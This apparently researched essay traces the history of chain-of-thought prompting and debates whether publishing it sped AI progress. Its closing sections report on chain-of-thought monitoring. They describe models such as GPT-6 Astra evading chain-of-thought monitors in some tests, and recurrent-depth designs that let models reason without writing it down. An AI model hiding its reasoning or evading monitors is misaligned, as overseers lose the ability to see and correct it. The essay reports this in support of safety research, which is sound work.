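The model release dates in the table come from *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

| Disclosure | What followed | Date | Months later |
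|---|---|---|---|
| Posts, July 2020 | Google's scratchpad paper | December 2021 | 17 |
| | Wei and colleagues' paper | January 2022 | 18 |
| Paper, January 2022 | Voting among chains (Google) and STaR (Stanford and Google) | March 2022 | 2 |
| | PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | 3 |
| | "Let's think step by step" (Tokyo and Google) | May 2022 | 4 |
| | Minerva, a mathematics model (Google) | June 2022 | 5 |
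| | *Let's Verify Step by Step* (OpenAI) | May 2023 | 16 |
| o1, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | January 2025 | 4 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 5 |
| | Qwen3 (Alibaba) | April 2025 | 7 |

The scratchpad paper may not have been a response to the 2020 posts, since Nye and colleagues started from what a transformer can't do in one pass. The clearest earlier example of the idea in a paper is Reynolds and McDonell's 2021 work on prompts. Wei and colleagues cited that work in January 2022, but for a different point, that results depend heavily on a prompt's wording.

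Nearly all of the quick response to the January paper came from Google, which already knew the method, so it is weaker evidence that publishing mattered than it looks. PaLM, the voting method and Minerva would presumably have used written steps even if the paper had stayed inside the company. STaR and the Tokyo paper came from universities, but each had an author with a post at Google. Among the papers with no such tie, DeepMind's comparison of rewards appeared later in 2022 (DeepMind was then a separate laboratory under the same parent company), and OpenAI's paper came 16 months after the January paper. OpenAI doesn't publish everything it does, so it may have used the idea sooner.

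Other labs responded to o1 quickly, even though OpenAI had not published its method. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google all released previews of reasoning models before the end of 2024, so the response was faster than the table shows. Some of this was parallel work rather than imitation, since DeepSeek had published GRPO months before o1.

Universities depended more on having the method than did companies with large base models, which seem to have needed only to know that it worked. Universities had published STaR and similar work on small models, but the 2025 projects that DeepSeek says R1 inspired came after DeepSeek had released a strong model and explained how it was trained. Keeping the method secret seems to have held back groups without the resources to rediscover it.

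The field also grew. Epoch AI's list, which includes only models with enough test scores to rank, has five models from February to August 2022 and about thirty from October 2024 to April 2025. By 2024 a company that fell behind on a widely reported test could lose customers, so it had a strong reason to respond, which companies did not have when a multiplication was posted on 4chan in 2020.

### Why the first lag was so long

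Eighteen months passed between the posts and a paper that measured the technique. The common explanations are that few people had access to GPT-3, the models of the time were too weak, and nobody had run a proper test.

Outsiders were slow because they had little access to large enough models. According to Gwern, the effect appears above 80 billion parameters, and for most of those 18 months GPT-3 was the only model of that size that people outside the laboratories could try. The laboratories also had few large models of their own. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022), by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, lists the language models that had set records across a broad range of tests. It lists none between 2020 and December 2021, when DeepMind announced Gopher, with 280 billion parameters. A 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA followed in January 2022,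 and PaLM in April.

Epoch AI marks all three models as unreleased, so outsiders couldn't use them. But more laboratories now had a model that benefited from writing out its steps, and the two Google papers appeared in the same few months. Lack of access can't explain OpenAI's silence, though, because its staff had GPT-3 from the beginning.

Weak models are only part of the explanation. The final paper's version history lists only LaMDA for the January version, but the January text also reports a check on GPT-3's largest model, davinci, with results "comparable" to those of the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA. Written steps raised LaMDA's score on MultiArith from 7.6% to 45.0%. If davinci was still the model of 2020, as its name suggests, a person with access could have measured roughly a sixfold gain on MultiArith that summer. That would have been a good result for a paper about how models work,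 but the same model would still have failed about six in seven GSM8K problems, too many for a useful product.

The test sets already existed too. Of the six sets of word problems in the January paper, four date from 2014 or 2015, including MultiArith, one from 2020, and one, GSM8K, from 2021. Kojima and colleagues later showed that such a test took weeks.

People probably expected too little of the models to run the test. Wei and colleagues opened their January paper with the view, standard at the time, that arithmetic and logic were still hard for language models even with hundreds of billions of parameters, and that scores on such tasks hardly rose with size. When Steinhardt's research group released MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, in 2021, at least one person told them it was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. Steinhardt recalls this in *AI forecasting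 one year in* (2022) and admits he had worried about the same thing.

So people could have fixed the missing measurement sooner than any other obstacle, and scarce access made it less likely that someone with the right idea also had the right model. In his note *Chain of thought reasoning*, Andy Matuschak treats the episode as a warning about AI risk, because it took a year and a half to learn that a public model could do much more than anyone had thought. Testing a model before release may therefore not show what it can do.

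The same facts suggest that the lag was ending anyway. Once several laboratories had models with more than 100 billion parameters, their staff would have tried them on word problems. Two groups at one company reported the effect within two months of each other.

### What forecasters expected

In August 2021, five months before the January paper, Steinhardt commissioned predictions of the best score any model would reach on MATH and three other tests by the end of June in each of the next four years. Professional forecasters on a platform called Hypermind competed for $5,000 on each question. The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022 and a little over 50% for 2025, which Steinhardt thought surprisingly high.

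On June 30, 2022, the day the first forecasts came due, Google announced that Minerva, a version of PaLM with extra training on mathematical and scientific text, had scored 50.3%. Steinhardt was told that the timing was a coincidence. If Google had announced the score a day later, the forecasts would have looked much more accurate for another year.

Hypermind's website limited how uncertain a forecast could be, which accounts for part of the error. Eli Lifland, who took part, replied to Steinhardt that the result, 50.3%, would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, using software that had no such limit. The result was at about the 75th percentile of that group's forecast for 2026.

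A few weeks later, Steinhardt and his research group attributed Minerva's strong performance to several causes, so written steps alone probably don't explain the whole 37.6-point miss.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Voting among many sampled solutions | Almost 17 points on MATH |
| 540 billion parameters instead of 62 billion | 7 points on MATH |
| Writing out steps | Not measured on MATH; for PaLM, about 40 points on GSM8K and 5 to 25 on other tasks |
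| Extra training on mathematical text | Not measured separately |

If written steps added 5 to 25 points on MATH, as they did on PaLM's other tests, they account for 13% to 66% of the miss. Voting depends on the model writing a different solution each time, so it makes sense to count it with the steps. Together they would account for at least 22 points, or 59% of the miss, and at most all of it. These bounds are loose because the gains overlap and the tasks with the smallest gains weren't mathematics.

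The forecasters also guessed too low on MMLU, a broad exam, predicting 57.1% when the best model scored 67.5%. That model, DeepMind's Chinchilla, came out a week before PaLM. Steinhardt dates the serious use of chain-of-thought prompting to PaLM, so the technique probably had little to do with the ten-point error on MMLU. People were underestimating language models in general, which must also explain some of the error on MATH.

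By August 2021, when the forecasts were made, the AI Dungeon transcripts had been public for 13 months. Forecasters who were paid for being right about AI either hadn't heard that GPT-3 did better at arithmetic when it wrote out its steps, or didn't think it would matter. Steinhardt, who had helped create the test, was less optimistic than they were. This fits the view that few people outside a small circle knew the technique from the 2020 posts or took it seriously.

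Minerva's result is weaker evidence about the effect of publication, because Google built Minerva on its own model and used prompting and voting methods developed by its own staff. The result would have surprised forecasters just as much if Google had kept the January chain-of-thought paper secret.

Forecasts improved after Minerva came out. In July 2022 Steinhardt predicted a score of 73% on MATH for June 2023, with an 80th percentile of 84%. OpenAI's step verifier reached 78.2% in May 2023, but it was tested on only 500 of the problems, so the result may not have counted under his rules. Steinhardt expected only 3 to 5 points of the coming year's gain to come from better chain-of-thought prompting, and more to come from choosing better among sampled solutions.

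### A break in the trend in 2024

If the 2022 papers sped up progress, there might be a bend in some long-running measure of what models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many tests into one number, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the lines meet on April 8, 2024, with progress of about 8 points a year before then and 15 after.

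Epoch AI's estimated date for the speed-up is five months before the release of o1-preview, the first reasoning model. The 90% interval for that date runs from March 2023 to August 2024 and ends a few weeks before the release, so something other than reasoning models could have caused the speed-up.

However, part of the gap comes from the method. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the fit that best predicted later results had separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, with a one-off jump between them. A fit whose two lines have to meet can't include a jump, so it puts the bend earlier.

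A later edition of the index gives enough to estimate how much earlier. Epoch AI puts o1-mini, a smaller model that came out with o1-preview, at 136.6, which is 6.6 points above the previous record from 12 weeks before. Other models were improving by about 6 points a year, which explains 1.4 of those points and leaves a jump of about 5. Reasoning models then improved by 14 points a year. Extending both lines backwards, they meet

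$$\frac{5}{14 - 6} \approx 0.63 \text{ years},$$

or seven to eight months, before September 2024. A sudden jump in September would thus look like a bend near the start of that year.

There are also signs of a real speedup before o1. The best score by a non-reasoning model rose only 0.3 points between March 2023 and the end of February 2024, then 3.5 points in under four months. No company had released a reasoning model by then, although most developers were already training their models to write out steps.

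METR, which tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks, estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), that length has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. On METR's older set of tasks, the doubling times since 2023 and 2024 were 165 and 109 days, so changing the tasks alone changed the estimated pace by about a fifth. Epoch AI estimates that progress on METR's measure sped up by 40% in October 2024, a month after o1-preview's release.

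METR's first hint of the change, in 2025, rested on six data points, according to the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year*. The post links the pace of progress to reinforcement learning and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once that training accounts for a sizable share of compute spending. If so, the change reflects spending on the method as well as the method itself.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues, comes closest to testing the effect of written steps over time. They ran 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 sets of problems and stopped them from writing anything before the answer. The length of task the models could do this way doubled every 373 days, compared with every 182 days in METR's original study, which let models write. The two trends separate after GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues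 conclude that most gains since then have come from written reasoning.

I would not rely on the exact ratio, because the tasks differ and the 95% interval for the slower trend (167 to 691 days) includes METR's figure.

### Why a trend cannot isolate one paper

All of these bends fall in 2024, but the data could not have shown one in January 2022, when Wei and colleagues' paper appeared. Epoch AI's series begins in December 2021, so it has almost no earlier data for comparison. METR's series includes only three models from before 2023 (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5).

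Both measures also plot a model's score at the model's release date. METR published its first estimates in 2025 but plots GPT-3 at 2020. If someone finds a better way to prompt an old model, the improvement raises the score at that model's release date and doesn't change the trend at the date of the discovery. A prompting technique therefore barely shows up on such a chart, however much it helps.

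The 2024 bend has several possible causes, so it can't be credited to any one of them. Epoch AI's 2026 report lists three changes that came within a few months of each other: models began to write long chains of thought, developers did more reinforcement learning, and they used more computation on each answer. The chain-of-thought papers relate to the first change and only distantly to the others.

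The acceleration may also be narrower than it looks. Progress sped up on three of Epoch AI's four measures, and those three draw mostly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no change, though it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that developers and test-makers respond to each other, so Epoch AI's index and METR's could share a measurement error and don't necessarily confirm each other. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Epoch AI calls a single breakpoint a simplification and says real accelerations might be more gradual.

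### An illustration of the delay

Suppose Wei and colleagues had never published. The delay to reasoning models can be split into two parts:

$$\text{delay} = m \times s,$$

where *m* is the number of months until someone else published a comparable paper, and *s* is the share of that wait that reasoning models would have inherited. If laboratories were waiting for something else, such as a stronger base model, *s* is near 0. If nothing could start without the paper, it is 1. Every number in the table is a guess, chosen to show how the answer depends on the assumptions.

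| Case | Months to a comparable paper | Share passed on | Delay | o1-preview appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 10% | 0.3 months | Late September 2024 |
| Middle | 10 | 25% | 2.5 months | Late November 2024 |
| High | 18 | 60% | 10.8 months | August 2025 |

In the low case, one of the groups already close to the result writes it up by spring. The scratchpad team had models working step by step in December 2021, and the EleutherAI experimenters were discussing their findings around then. The share is small because OpenAI had started on verifiers in 2021, using human-written solutions.

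The middle case counts the delay up to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when millions of people could ask a capable model to show its working. It assumes that a quarter of that delay would have carried over to reasoning models, because some laboratories would have taken longer to decide to fund work on reasoning.

The high case assumes that the whole lag from July 2020 to January 2022 would have been repeated. That is hard to believe, since by 2022 more laboratories had large models and more people were testing them. The high case also assumes that the papers played a large part in persuading laboratories to invest. Even under these assumptions, if OpenAI had still hired Jason Wei in February 2023, it would have had another source after 13 months, and the delay to o1 would fall from 10.8 months to 7.8.

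The evidence on dates narrows the wait, *m*, fairly well, and 18 months is probably too long. It hardly constrains the share, *s*. With a ten-month wait, a share of 60% gives a delay of six months and a share of 10% gives a delay of one month, and no published date or trend line supports one share over the other.

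## The argument over whether publication mattered

The dates don't show how much a delay to the 2022 papers would have delayed reasoning models. Conjecture and Paul Christiano argued about this in February 2023, 19 months before OpenAI released o1-preview. Neither side knew how the technique would develop, so some of their claims can be checked against later events.

### The exchange of February 2023

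Conjecture published *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* on 15 February 2023 as a reply to Christiano. He had written about the effects of research on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers. He argued for worrying less about safety research that also makes models more capable, because other people would soon have done most of the same work and because holding back creates an "overhang", in which models can do more than anyone has yet got them to do. In his view, people then underestimate the models for longer, and progress comes more abruptly once they notice.

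Conjecture rejected both reasons. It argued that before ChatGPT, few researchers worked on the most advanced models and they faced little commercial pressure, so an idea that looked obvious to one person could go unused. It also saw no clear difference between closing an overhang and discovering a new ability. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting. It claimed that the technique's slow spread beyond the circle around AI Dungeon had "drastically slowed down progress along the growth curve" until laboratories began training models to use it. Conjecture put the delay at a few years, but it was 18 months.

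Christiano replied in the comments on LessWrong. He doubted that AI Dungeon was the source of the idea, and didn't think the people who made GSM8K or Minerva had borrowed it from players. He called writing out steps "just the thing you try" if you want an AI to do math problems. He thought the technique caught on around the time of PaLM because PaLM was large and capable enough to use it, and that it then spread so fast that the delay in adopting it had almost no effect on when advanced AI would arrive. Any effect, he thought, would have come from companies scaling up their investment later.

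He also asked what anyone had gained by training models to write chains of thought. As far as he could see, this wasn't part of ChatGPT, Codex, or DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode.

Conjecture replied that several sources, including comments by Gwern, had traced the idea to AI Dungeon. It then described two kinds of effects from publication. The first-order effects were that many groups started fine-tuning models on chains of thought, with PaLM as the biggest public example, and that the prompt alone made models more useful for companies' own research. The second-order effect was that models looked more impressive and served customers better, which drew attention and money, and the money would compound more the earlier it came.

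Conjecture was right that Google had moved from prompting to training within a year, but PaLM was a poor example, because Google got it to write out its steps by prompting, not fine-tuning. A better example was Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had fine-tuned partly on chains of thought and released in October 2022. The lead authors of its paper included Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung, and the same few people did both the prompting and the training work.

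The two sides eventually agreed that if publication mattered, it was most likely by attracting investment. They still disagreed about how much money a better score on word problems could attract.

### Whether an early gain compounds

Conjecture's post included a graph of two exponential curves. One got a small boost early and reached a line marking the first lethal AI system much sooner than the other. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that the "small" boost was worth a third to a half of the time left before the catastrophe. Another commenter estimated that the boosted curve was about twice as high as the other when it reached the line, which meant the boost was a doubling of capability.

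Shah's main objection was mathematical. Suppose that capability C grows in proportion to its current level:

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = kC, \qquad C(t) = C_0 e^{kt}.$$

A one-off discovery multiplies C by some factor g. The new curve is

$$g\,C_0 e^{kt} = C_0 e^{k\left(t + \frac{\ln g}{k}\right)},$$

which is the old curve moved earlier by (ln g)/k. The size of the move depends on the gain and on the growth rate, but not on how far away a milestone is. To find out how much a discovery shortened the wait, Shah said, you only need to estimate how long everyone else would have taken to make the same amount of progress.

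Suppose capability quadruples every year, which means that it doubles every six months, and that a discovery doubles it today.

| Months from now | Without the discovery | With the discovery | Gap | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 months |
| 18 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 6 months |
| 36 | 64 | 128 | 64 | 6 months |
| 60 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 1,024 | 6 months |

The gap becomes enormous, as Conjecture's graph illustrates, but the lead stays at six months throughout. The last column is the relevant one for someone who cares about when AI becomes dangerous.

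Conjecture defended its point with an example about money. If a discovery brings in an extra $2 billion of investment now, and that grows at 20% a year, it is worth far more than $2 billion after ten years. This is true, since 2 × 1.2¹⁰ is about 12.4. But if the field was already spending $10 billion and growing at the same rate, the extra money takes it to $12 billion, which it would have reached in a year anyway. Spending after ten years is $74 billion instead of $62 billion, and every later level of spending arrives exactly one year early.

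### When someone else would have found it anyway

These calculations assume that nobody else ever makes the discovery, which neither side believed. If somebody else makes it ten months later, the slower curve doubles then and meets the faster one. Early publication would bring the milestone of four times today's level forward by four months, from month 10 to month 6. The 64-fold milestone would come at month 30 in both cases.

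On this model, finding a one-off gain early has no effect after the date when others would have found it. o1-preview came out 32 months after the January 2022 paper. If growth was exponential and a comparable paper would have appeared within those 32 months, the prompt's direct effect on models' abilities had disappeared by the time o1-preview arrived. This supports Christiano's estimate of almost zero more strongly than Shah's own argument did.

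Other growth models give different answers. One commenter, who worked at OpenAI, agreed with Shah about exponentials but thought compounding might work in a hyperbolic model, where growth speeds up as capability rises. Take

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = kC^2,$$

with capability starting at 1 and k set so that it would shoot off to infinity after 60 months. A doubling today brings that forward to month 30. The lead is then 30 months for every milestone, so it still doesn't increase with distance. It is simply the time the field would have taken to double by itself. The same is true whenever growth depends only on the current level, because a one-off gain just moves the field forward along a path it was already on.

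The hyperbolic model differs in the effect of rediscovery. If others find the same doubling at month 10, capability has already grown from 1 to 1.2, so it doubles to 2.4 and reaches infinity at month 35 instead of month 30. Finding the doubling ten months late permanently sets the field back five months, because capability grew more slowly during those ten months.

Conjecture's argument is strongest if publication changed the growth rate itself. If excitement about the papers brought in enough money to cut the doubling time permanently from 6 months to 5.5, the 64-fold milestone would come 3 months early and the 1,024-fold milestone 5 months early, so the lead would grow over time. If another paper would have caused the same excitement ten months later, the lead would be about one month.

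Christiano thought part of an early gain would be lost later, because the field would run into other limits sooner, such as the supply of chips and trained people. He considered it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring forward the eventual result by only half a year.

According to another participant, unpublished work at AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology, suggested that large advances in AI and other fields had no effect on the percentage rate of progress afterwards. If that is right, it supports Shah's plain exponential model over Conjecture's compounding and Christiano's later slowdown. But the participant called the work very preliminary.

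### How the predictions held up

The release of o1 clearly answered Christiano's question about what training on chains of thought had achieved. In July 2023, in the comments on his own post, he guessed that "end-to-end optimization", meaning training a system directly on its final results, would make at most a marginal difference to what models could do. He believed that models used chains of thought well almost entirely because they had copied human ones. DeepSeek later got R1-Zero to reason far better by rewarding right answers, without giving it human solutions to imitate in that training.

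Conjecture, then, had a better sense of how important the technique would become. It could still have been wrong about publication, because a technique can be very important and yet so easy to find that the first paper on it changes little.

Christiano's prediction about how quickly laboratories would catch up held up better. He wrote in February that progress was unlikely to stay slow just because nobody had thought of chain of thought, since people fix that sort of gap quickly once they care, perhaps by going straight to a more sophisticated version. Laboratories had their own reasoning models within months of o1. His claim that the models of 2020 weren't good enough is more doubtful, because Wei and colleagues' check suggests that the original GPT-3 gained from chain of thought.

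The timing of investment doesn't fit Conjecture's argument well. Amodei dated the large-scale spending on reinforcement learning for chains of thought to 2024, two years after the papers. The boom in AI investment followed ChatGPT, which the public could try for free. The record score that Wei and colleagues reported in spring 2022 came from PaLM, which outsiders couldn't use, so it probably attracted less investment than ChatGPT did.

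The papers might still have led to some of the funding by persuading executives at Google or OpenAI that bigger models would learn to reason. The results did suggest this, since accuracy kept rising with model size when models wrote out their steps. No public record from either company shows an executive giving that reason for a budget.

### Drawing attention to a known idea

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the kind of harm Conjecture described an attention hazard. He used the term in a 2011 paper on information hazards, the ways true information can cause harm. An attention hazard arises when drawing attention to a potent idea increases risk, even though the idea is already known. Bostrom reasoned that someone who wants to do harm has a huge number of possible methods to consider, and a public discussion that singles out a few of them saves that person the work of searching.

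In January 2022, a laboratory deciding what to research next could have chosen larger models, better data, external memory, image input or many other things. Chain-of-thought prompting was already public, in forum threads that few researchers had read. "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" showed researchers that the idea was worth their time.

The concept helps to separate two questions that the 2023 exchange treated as one. Christiano argued that people had already found the technique several times, but that doesn't answer a worry about attention, because an attention hazard only arises with ideas that somebody already has. To answer it, he needed to show that the laboratories were already paying attention to this area of research. There is decent evidence that OpenAI was, since it had built GSM8K and its verifier in 2021, and that Google was, since its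 staff wrote the scratchpad paper. The evidence is thinner for the other companies.

o1 is a clearer case of an attention hazard than the 2022 papers. From its scores, other companies could learn, without knowing the method, that training a large model on long chains of thought was a good bet among the many they could have made.

### Multiple discovery

In the 1950s and 1960s, the sociologist Robert Merton studied discoveries that two or more people made independently. He argued that these "multiples" are the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries with only one apparent author would have had several if other researchers had not seen the first publication and stopped their own work.

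The list of people who found chain-of-thought prompting on their own probably undercounts those who would have found it without the paper. After January 2022, anyone who worked on language models could read about the method, so nobody could discover it independently. Groups that were getting close would have dropped the idea or cited the paper.

Merton's work is less helpful on timing. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 multiples. In about a fifth, by their count, the discoveries came within a year of each other, and in about a third they came ten or more years apart. So an idea that is bound to be discovered can still arrive a decade late. Conjecture makes a version of this point when it complains that markets aren't efficient.

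A rough calculation for chain-of-thought prompting is possible. A generous count gives five separate discoveries in the 18 months before the January paper: the 4chan players, the Hacker News user blixt, Reynolds and McDonell, the EleutherAI experimenters and the scratchpad team. That is one every 3.6 months. If discoveries arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance that nobody makes another one in the next ten months is

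$$e^{-10/3.6} \approx 6\%.$$

But most of those people didn't measure the effect. Only the scratchpad paper and Wei and colleagues' paper had scores on sets of problems, so measured results appeared about once every nine months. At that rate, the chance of a gap of at least ten months is about 33%. If the scratchpad paper is excluded because it is mostly about trained models, the rate is one every 18 months and the chance is 57%.

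These rates come from a handful of events, and some of the five discoverers may have heard about the idea from one another. The rate was probably also rising as more people got access to large models. Still, the calculation shows how the two sides could have been arguing about different things. Christiano was counting people who had the idea, and on that count a long delay is very unlikely. Conjecture was concerned with when the field noticed the idea, which depended on a kind of work that far fewer people were doing.

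### The Visible Thoughts Project

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has argued since the 2000s that advanced AI could destroy humanity, announced the Visible Thoughts Project in November 2021, about two months before Wei and colleagues' paper. The project was one of the earliest public proposals to train a model on written reasoning.

MIRI wanted transcripts of text adventures in the style of AI Dungeon, in which the writer would record the narrator's thoughts before each passage, such as what a character wants or what ought to happen next. It offered $200,000 for the first ten transcripts and up to $1 million more to anyone who could produce them at scale. MIRI hypothesized that a model trained on this data would be more understandable. It added that the model might also be more capable, though that wasn't the goal.

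MIRI's project was in some ways closer to a reasoning model than either prompting paper was, because MIRI planned to train a model to write its reasoning. It is good evidence for the easy-discovery view, since a small nonprofit with no large model of its own had decided that written thoughts were worth paying for and guessed that they might improve performance. The evidence would be stronger if the idea had clearly been independent, but MIRI took its format from the game in which players had first got GPT-3 to work through sums, so its staff may have known about those results.

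The project is also evidence against part of Conjecture's story. MIRI announced it publicly, with a seven-figure sum attached, on a forum that researchers at the leading laboratories read. But the announcement included no scores, so those researchers could learn from it only that some people expected the method to work. If researchers had just needed to hear the idea, the announcement would have been enough.

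In late 2021 MIRI, one of the groups most worried about AI, was trying to make more written reasoning publicly available, and it considered this safety work. That makes it harder to argue that careful people would have kept chain-of-thought prompting quiet.

### The case for secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against openness in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* because he was concerned about competition with China. He wrote that improvements in training methods are worth as much as far larger computing clusters, that laboratories were then developing the methods that would lead to human-level AI, and that their security was so poor that China could steal those methods. He wanted the laboratories to guard them as closely as military secrets.

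Aschenbrenner counted chain of thought among the cheap changes that had unlocked abilities models already had. He estimated that it helped on math and reasoning problems as much as a more than tenfold increase in training computation. That is close to Davidson and colleagues' figure of 9 for PaLM on word problems and far above their estimates of 1.2 to 2 for most other tests. By his logic, Google published something very valuable in January 2022.

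A prompting technique is harder to keep secret than a training method. Training a large model involves data, code and hundreds of small decisions that outsiders can't work out from the finished product, while a prompting technique can be described in one sentence. A chatbot that writes out its steps also shows the technique to every customer, so a company could have kept it secret only by hiding the steps or not releasing the product. OpenAI hid o1's steps in 2024, partly for competitive reasons.

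Even then, the secret protected OpenAI for only about four months. Aschenbrenner could answer that OpenAI gave away the important part by announcing that the method worked. Secrecy like a weapons program's would have meant no announcement, no scores and no product. No company that sells language models has been willing to do that for long, and Google had even less reason to in 2022, since nobody there treated a paper about word problems as a strategic asset.

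Companies still guard their chains of thought. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had strengthened its protections against unauthorized distillation of its models.

### Whether earlier was worse

Christiano and Conjecture agreed more about the harm of speeding up AI progress than the tone of their exchange suggests. In February 2023, Christiano wrote that faster progress had probably gone from good to bad, in expectation, around the time of GPT-3. Conjecture placed the change around GPT-2. If either is right, speeding up the field in 2022 was probably harmful, though if publishing chain-of-thought prompting did bring reasoning models forward, it may not have done much harm.

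Christiano thought the harm was smaller than it looked because of the overhang. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* he estimated that speeding up AI by one day now, through better use of existing models, slows it by about half a day later, because the easy improvements will already have been made when large investments arrive. He was open to any figure from 0 to 0.9 days. He also guessed that a day close to the arrival of very powerful AI is about twice as valuable as a day now, because safety researchers will have more dangerous systems to study and governments will be attentive.

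Let b be the share of a day that comes back and v the value of a later day compared with a present one. Speeding up by one day is worth

$$bv - 1$$

present days. At Christiano's guesses, 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0, so the acceleration neither helps nor hurts. With b at 0.9 it is worth 0.8 of a day, and with b at 0 it costs a full day. For the 2.5-month acceleration in the middle case of the earlier illustration, the result runs from a gain of 2 months to a loss of 2.5.

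The answer depends almost entirely on b, which Christiano admitted could be negative. Averaged over every kind of progress, b has to be zero, since speeding up everything by a day brings the end forward by exactly a day. He expected it to be higher in cheap areas where new money could quickly pay for work nobody had bothered to do. Chain-of-thought prompting in 2022 fits that description well.

The commenter from OpenAI set a stricter test, under which closing an overhang is clearly good only if somebody would almost certainly have closed it anyway and closing it early has no effect on later discoveries. Chain-of-thought prompting probably meets the first condition. It may fail the second, because developers went on to train models to produce such chains, and learning of the prompting technique earlier could have led them to start that training earlier.

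Safety researchers and governments also learned from publication what models could do. Christiano's "wild guess" was that sharing information about capabilities does five to ten times more good than harm. He argued that people who work with the models every day know roughly how good they are, so most of what they publish is news only to outsiders. The 2022 papers don't fit this argument neatly, because researchers in the field had expected little from language models on arithmetic and the results were news to them as well.

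### Readable reasoning

Christiano also welcomed chain of thought because he believed it is safer to get a given level of ability from a weaker model that works in steps people can understand than from a stronger model that doesn't. People can read and judge each step and intervene partway through. The model can also be smaller, which he thought made it less likely to learn to deceive the people training it. He called systems built from chains of thought and divided tasks the most plausible route from today's AI to trustworthy systems that exceed human ability.

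Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that developers wouldn't stay on that route. He expected them to train models end to end on complicated tasks because that would work better, and he thought this training would make the models' reasoning harder to follow. He also expected chains of thought to become less faithful as models improved, and hidden computation to replace them. Christiano revised his post to clarify that he recommended learning more about how to build with readable steps, not more end-to-end training.

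Habryka was right about the training method, since o1 and R1 were both trained with reinforcement learning on results. For some time, however, he seemed to be wrong about whether people could read the chains, which stayed mostly legible. The gap between what models could do with and without written steps also widened, as Christiano had offered to bet it would. Ward and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. A later commenter told Habryka that his prediction looked largely false for as long as transformers remained the dominant design.

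By 2025 many safety researchers regarded models' written reasoning as unexpected good luck. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) called it a unique opportunity, because a person or another model can read a chain of thought and look for an intent to misbehave. The signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and several smaller groups. They warned that the method misses some misbehavior and that the opportunity might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions affected it. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading the chains can be "far more effective" than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs.

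In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that models were poor at controlling what they wrote while reasoning, which made it harder for them to hide anything there.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write down anything incriminating, and in some tests where OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it succeeded. OpenAI added that Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol overall and that the company had seen no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI called preserving monitorability a core goal, but concluded that it also needed ways of checking models that don't rely on the chain of thought.

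Reports about Astra's design had caused alarm the same week. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch article, describes a technique called recurrent depth. In general, such a network can run some of its layers several times before it writes the next token, so it can do more computation without writing more text. Astra reportedly makes only limited use of the technique. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety group Redwood Research, said that OpenAI could now choose to increase it massively. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that Pachocki co-authored the 2025 paper on monitorability.

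The technical reason for chains of thought was that transformers have a fixed number of layers. Recurrent depth weakens that reason, because a model that can run its layers repeatedly has less need to write down intermediate results. Habryka's critic made his objection conditional on that need, and the condition may be starting to fail.

The news since September has mostly been worse. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November, examined how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Better pre-training and some design changes improved reasoning without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. Both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but the researchers concluded that models "will become harder to monitor" as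 they scale up. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) a week later. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes its finding that the newest Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests.

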